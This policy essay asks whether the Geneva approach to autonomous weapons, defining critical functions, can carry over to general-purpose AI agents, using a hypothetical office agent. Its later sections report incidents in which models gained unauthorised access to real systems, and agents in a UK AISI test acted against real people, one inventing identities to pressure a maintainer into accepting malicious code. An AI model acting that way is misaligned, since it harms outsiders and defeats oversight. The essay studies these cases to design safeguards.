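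Legal responsibility stays with Nolla, which may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The state does not endorse the technology. Nolla must report to the state every month on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes. The company is also exploring birth control, which the software does not currently prescribe. Adding it to the proposal would require a written amendment signed by all the parties, so an ordinary update cannot give the software a new function.

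### How people supervise agents in practice

Few agents have physicians assigned to check them, and for most, the person who approves an action is whoever started the task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on what these users do. Anthropic studied sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email.

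Claude Code normally asks permission before it changes files or runs commands, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it may be better supervision than repeatedly clicking "yes". But the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time or caught the errors that mattered. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

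Giving an agent a fixed level of autonomy is a problem when the level depends on a setting that one programmer may switch within an afternoon. Claude Code is roughly at level 4 of the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed when approvals are on, and moves towards level 5 when they are off, although the user can still interrupt and redirect it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents have become much more capable since, so that figure is probably higher now.

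Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls made by customers' agents came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, often with little context. Anthropic could not see approval steps that customers had built into their own software, or check whether the person involved was paying attention.

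The 0.8% is reassuring about single actions but less so about whole tasks. If irreversible actions were spread at random, about a third of tasks with 50 tool calls would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, though. A customer service agent may send messages all day, while an agent that analyses data may never do anything its user can't undo.

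## How far the weapons lesson carries to general-purpose agents

Few writers have compared autonomous weapons with general-purpose agents in any detail. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, links the two in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. People now ask how to keep the actions of AI agents in line with human intent, and diplomats in Geneva began discussing much the same concern in 2014, well before large language models became famous. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, treat autonomy in weapons and the safety of frontier AI as different problems. No government has applied the Geneva wording to civilian agents, so its effect on them can only be inferred.

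The ICRC has drawn lessons in the other direction, from civilian machines to weapons. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the GGE that followed a meeting with independent experts, mainly uses the examples of industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars. Safety standards for these machines set strict requirements for human supervision and shutdown, predictability and reliability, and the conditions in which the machine may operate. The ICRC reasoned that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, operating time and area would likewise make its effects easier to predict. The Geneva drafts came to include such limits, and because civilian machines already have similar ones, applying them to civilian software is a smaller step than it may seem. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva,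 adds a newer lesson from cars, that real-world testing uncovers faults that simulation misses.

Each of these civilian machines has one known job, though. An autopilot only flies an aircraft, so the engineers who write its safety standard can list most of the ways it might fail. That is much harder to do for an agent that takes on whatever task its user types.

### An office agent

A hypothetical software company with 3,000 customers gives a general-purpose agent access to its email, its payment account and the system it uses to publish updates to its program. Customers' computers install these updates automatically.

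Identifying this agent's critical functions requires asking whom an error could hurt and whether anyone could undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and how hard a rollback would be in practice, not on who authorised the action. A manager's approval may make a payment less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover.

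| Function | Whom an error could harm | Can anyone undo it? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and sort email | mostly the company | yes | no |
| Draft an email | nobody yet | yes | no |
| Send an email outside the company | the recipient, or people it mentions | no | yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | the supplier and the company | yes, until the next payment | yes |
| Send a payment | the company and the rightful payee | only if the recipient or a bank returns it | yes |
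| Write and test code in a sealed environment | nobody yet | yes | no |
| Publish code to customers | up to 3,000 customers | a new version can replace it, but the damage may remain | yes |
| Change its own permissions | anyone the new permissions reach | sometimes | yes |

These marks are a judgement, because no law sets them. The mark for bank details is the easiest to miss, because changing an account number determines where the next payment goes but looks like clerical work.

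### What carries over

A rule tied to a function can still apply when the technology changes. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, dates the Phalanx gun's entry into service to 1980, and the definition that governments agreed 46 years later covers it unchanged. In den Bosch told governments a week after the adoption that the definition was meant to "withstand the test of time", according to a United Nations transcript. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* includes an older example. The treaty's first protocol prohibits weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays can't detect, but doesn't prohibit other fragmentation weapons. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve every payment to a new payee would apply to models that nobody has built yet.

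The best reply is that a function can keep its name while the work behind it is done elsewhere. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes this argument about language-model agents that analyse intelligence, combine data and help manage battles. Armed forces want these agents because they take initiative and interpret what they find. The paper argues that the same abilities leave human judgement with little effect wherever the agents work, and so conflict with the standard of human judgement and control discussed in Geneva. The office agent poses a milder version of the problem. A manager who approves every payment still depends on the agent to decide which invoices to show and which ones look urgent. The payment rule would still apply if the model changed, but it might then protect the company less.

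The rule also covers simple software. A short script that pays every invoice in a folder at midnight can lose as much money as an agent built on the newest model. A test of sophistication would miss the script, much as the British definition missed weapons that only followed rules. One objection is that the rule also covers standing orders and automatic replies, which companies have used for decades without much trouble. Navies raised a similar objection about their defensive guns. An exclusion for specific targets removes standing orders, because the person who set one up chose the payee and the amount. Automatic replies are harmless enough that a regulator could exempt them by name.

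A third advantage is that lawmakers can decide what a rule covers before deciding how strict it should be. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC called the definition in paragraph 25 the foundation for all the provisions after it, and dealt with prohibitions, human control and testing separately. A regulator could similarly agree with companies that publishing code is a critical function, then revise the permitted number of releases every year as agents improve.

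But the separation between definition and policy has never been as clean in practice as on paper. Governments fought over single words in the definition because they could foresee the limits that might follow, and AI companies would have the same reason to fight. Definition and policy would also be harder to separate for agents. The law of war already treated attacks as grave before anyone defined an autonomous weapon, whereas somebody who marks "send an email" as critical has already made much of the policy decision.

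### A named invoice and a spending category

Paragraph 25's distinction between a specific target, which people have determined, and a mere category transfers to payments surprisingly well.

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to pay invoice 4471 from a printing firm, for 1,840 euros. The manager has chosen the target, and the agent only carries out the payment. If the manager instead tells it to buy whatever the office needs this month, up to 2,000 euros, the agent chooses the sellers, the goods and the amounts. The manager may be spending about the same sum but has delegated much more of the decision.

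"Pay the invoices in this folder" falls between the two. If the manager has looked at the six invoices in the folder, they are a specific group. A seventh that arrives overnight is like the ambulance that joins a convoy after the officer has stopped watching. A company can solve this problem more easily than an army can, because it can lock the list when the manager approves it and make the payment system reject any other invoice.

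Even a named invoice can be too vague a target. If somebody changes the printing firm's bank details between the approval and the payment, the agent will pay the invoice the manager chose but send the money to the wrong person. The target for a payment should therefore specify the payee, the account and the amount. For a software release, it should specify the exact version of the code, and for an email, both the text and the recipient.

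An exclusion that depends on a human's choice is much easier to enforce in office work than on the battlefield, because a computer can check exactly whether an action matches the choice. A missile's sensors can only estimate whether the truck ahead is the one its operator chose, but a payment system can compare two account numbers, and a publishing system can confirm that the code being released is identical to the code a programmer approved.

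The measures in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS translate into permissions for the cases in which the agent does choose:

| Geneva measure | Payments | Publishing code |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | suppliers already on file | one named program |
| Duration | permission expires on Friday evening | permission expires after the release |
| Area | one bank account | a test group of 30 customers |
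| Number of engagements | ten payments of up to 200 euros | one release |
| No change of mission parameters | the agent cannot add payees or raise limits | the agent cannot enlarge the test group |
| Deactivation | anyone in the finance office can cancel the permission | a programmer can halt the release |

Governments removed the cap on engagements and the rule on mission parameters from the final Geneva text, but these may be the two most useful measures for the office agent. If each payment is limited to 200 euros but the number of payments is not, an agent that goes wrong overnight could make a hundred payments and lose 20,000 euros. A cap of ten payments would limit the loss to 2,000 euros. The rule on mission parameters matters because an agent that can edit the company's systems may be able to edit its own limits.

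The cap on the number of actions works badly for code. A munition that destroys itself can strike only once, and its warhead limits the damage. But one bad release can reach all 3,000 customers within an hour, so allowing only one release does little to limit the harm. The company needs to limit how many people an action reaches, so the table has 30 customers where the draft would have a search area.

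Somebody has to enforce such limits while the system runs. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that commanders will not field an autonomous system with confidence unless they can limit what it may do, against which targets and with what human involvement. It presents enforcement as a condition for using such systems quickly, rather than only a source of delay. The same is probably true in a finance office, where a manager may reasonably let an agent pay bills overnight if the bank will block any payment after the tenth.

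### Many functions and no single law

The comparison between weapons and general-purpose agents is weakest when it comes to choosing which functions are critical. Weapons have two or three critical functions, which matter because of a single body of law, international humanitarian law (IHL). Switzerland proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that refers directly to IHL. DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* describes the definition as covering weapons that can partly or wholly replace a human in carrying out tasks governed by IHL when using force.

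No comparable single body of law covers the office agent. Contract law governs some of its emails, data protection law governs others, and payments, computer misuse and product safety each have their own rules. Its functions can also change, because the company may connect it to the payroll or the door locks next month. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that general-purpose agents may pass risks from one system to another, or behave unexpectedly in contexts nobody anticipated.

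One reply is that lawmakers can apply the Swiss method one law at a time, without a complete list. For each law, they can find the tasks it already reserves for a responsible person and ask what should happen when software performs them. The EU did roughly this for credit decisions and face recognition, and Utah did it for acne prescriptions, without either having to define a general-purpose agent first.

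This approach works where a law exists, but it leaves gaps. An agent could send a town council 5,000 polite, truthful and slightly different letters about a planning decision. No single letter would break a rule, but together they could cause the council to miss letters from residents. A general clause about serious or irreversible effects on other people might cover the case, but it would be vague. The objection therefore rules out copying a short formula such as "select and attack" into a law about agents. It is much weaker against rules for particular sectors, which can start from functions that legislators already understand.

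### Capability and permission

The test in paragraph 25 is what a weapon "is capable of" doing. That suits munitions, because a munition cannot kill anyone until somebody builds it with a warhead. But almost any capable model could send payments, publish code or write to strangers if a user gave it the password to the right account, so a test of capability alone would put nearly every general-purpose agent under every rule. Even a version of the office agent with permission only to read email would count as a payment system.

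A test for agents therefore has to look at permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines its levels of autonomy by what an organisation authorises an agent to do. At the third level, people supervise the agent and approve its actions, or those actions are reversible or have other protections. At the fourth, nobody supervises execution, and the organisation relies on the goals and constraints it set beforehand, even for irreversible actions. The step from the third level to the fourth closely resembles the step from version 3 of the radar-hunting munition to version 4, because both require people to finish their judgement before the machine starts.

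*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that permission has to stay separate from competence. There is a precedent in weapons policy, where Tan reads the Pentagon's definition as covering weapons that are both "able and authorized" to select and engage targets without human intervention. In an office, an unreliable agent with the bank password is a more urgent problem than a far more capable one under close supervision.

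Written permissions may not match what an agent can actually do. A company can forbid purchases in its policy and leave a credit card saved in the browser. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent working through the same screens as a person could use stored card details without setting off any warning. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. They were also running without their usual cyber safeguards for the evaluation.

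The better test is what an agent can do with the tools, passwords and network connections it actually has. This again makes "capable" the criterion, but applies it to one installation rather than to the model. An inspector can check it by asking the agent to buy something and seeing whether money leaves the account.

### Harm from harmless steps

Mitchell and colleagues raise a different problem, that operations which each seem safe may combine to do harm. For example, a thief posing as the printing firm might email the company to say that the firm's bank account has changed. The agent then does only ordinary office work. It reads the email, updates the supplier's record, prepares invoice 4471 for payment and, once the manager approves it, sends the money to the thief.

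A defender of the function list could answer that a chain usually can't hurt an outsider without an action that reaches the outside world. The company can guard those actions without understanding every possible chain. In this case, it could require a phone call to the supplier, on a number it already had, before anyone changes an account.

That answer works better for money than for information. The agent might read a confidential salary list while preparing a budget, then an hour later email a job applicant what people in the team usually earn. It has permission to do both. Somebody reviewing the email would see a helpful reply, with no sign of where the figure came from. A rule about combinations would help. For example, the company could block outside email for the rest of any session in which the agent has opened a confidential file. But the eight functions in the table make 28 pairs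 and 56 sets of three, and order can matter too. Nobody will assess all of them, so a function list reduces this kind of harm but cannot rule it out.

### Approval without a check

A list of critical functions usually leads to a requirement that a person approve certain actions. The United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries* warns that, over a long chain of actions, an agent may misinterpret or override an instruction to ask first, so the payment system has to enforce the requirement.

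In its 2019 paper, the ICRC said that a person supervising a machine needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening. It warned that human supervision is still not a complete safeguard, partly because of automation bias and partly because of the "moral buffer", a tendency to feel less responsible for what a machine has done. The manager who approved invoice 4471 had plenty of time and a "refuse" button, but lacked awareness because the screen showed the invoice number and amount but not that the account had changed the day before.

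Users may approve actions without looking at them. This is a serious objection to a rule that only requires approval, but it applies at least as much to labels for the whole agent. Certifying an agent at the level where its user approves consequential actions does not establish that the user looks at them. A rule about a particular function can at least specify what the approval screen must show. For payments, that would be the account, any recent change to it, and who asked for the change.

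In a related complaint about military AI agents, *The Controllability Trap* (2026) argues that years of UN talks and national policies concentrated on the principle of human control and gave too little detail about which mechanisms a given system needs, who operates them and what happens when they fail. Anyone who copied only the Geneva phrase about human judgement and control into a civilian rule would repeat that mistake.

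### The case for judging the whole system

Some dangers don't depend on what any one company lets an agent do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. A typical threshold is whether a model could give serious help to somebody making a biological weapon. Nobody could identify this danger by listing the office agent's functions, because it comes from what a different user might do with the same model. The agent's permissions also wouldn't restrict thieves who copied the model.

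Capability thresholds do not measure autonomy, but *Defining AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. It endorses measuring how much user involvement an agent requires. The developer is best placed to test what a model can do, whoever uses it, while the company that installs the model knows which accounts it has connected to it. A rule that made only one of them responsible would not make use of what the other knows.

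Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue for a line around a type of agent. They describe five levels:

- The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
- The model chooses which tool to run and with what inputs.
- The model decides which steps to take, when, and whether to continue.
- The model writes new code and runs it.

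"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes building agents at the highest level of autonomy because the risks to people grow as users give up control. It finds no clear benefit to set against those risks. It argues that semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Their scale provides a better argument against function lists than the general claim about risk does. Up to the fourth level, people decide which functions exist and the agent only decides how to use them, so a careful company can write a complete list. At the fifth level, the agent can write a function that nobody listed. If the office agent has no tool for deleting customer records but can run its own code on the company's main server, it can write that tool itself. The closest parallel among weapons is one that rewrites its own target profile.

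Yet writing and running code is also a function, and how dangerous it is depends on where the code runs. In a sealed environment without passwords or a network connection, a program the office agent writes can't reach a customer. Mitchell and colleagues allow for this when they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", although their five-level scale leaves those words out. If those words apply, the ban is narrow, and much of it would follow from marking two functions as critical: running self-written code outside a sealed environment, and changing one's own permissions. Otherwise, the ban would cover the coding agents that programmers now use every day. The claim that such agents have no clear benefit was arguable in early 2025 and is hard to defend now.

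### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026, agents went beyond their task during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a challenge against simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

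AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

A function list would probably have caught most of this if its author had not treated "internet access" as a single item. The test did not require opening accounts, writing to strangers or proposing changes to other people's software, all of which affect other people in a way that downloading a tool does not. A list that separated these functions would have led AISI to allow downloads from chosen sites and block the rest. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into this kind of test.

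The list would have been less useful for an agent whose job includes such actions. The office agent may legitimately propose a change to a software project that its company uses. The function "propose a change" covers both honest corrections and malicious changes, whether the agent gives its real name or a false one. In the British case, the outcome depended on a person who read the code, and AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Its staff noticed the activity afterward through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

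Limits on each agent would also not have covered some interactions between agents. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. A company that allows each of its twenty office agents ten payments has allowed two hundred in total, so a cap meant to contain one mistake has to count the payments of all the agents that could make that mistake.

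Giving weaker models internet access had been reasonable, but AISI admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A capability threshold could have helped, even though it is not tied to any particular function, because reaching it would have prompted the institute to review its list of permissions before the next test.
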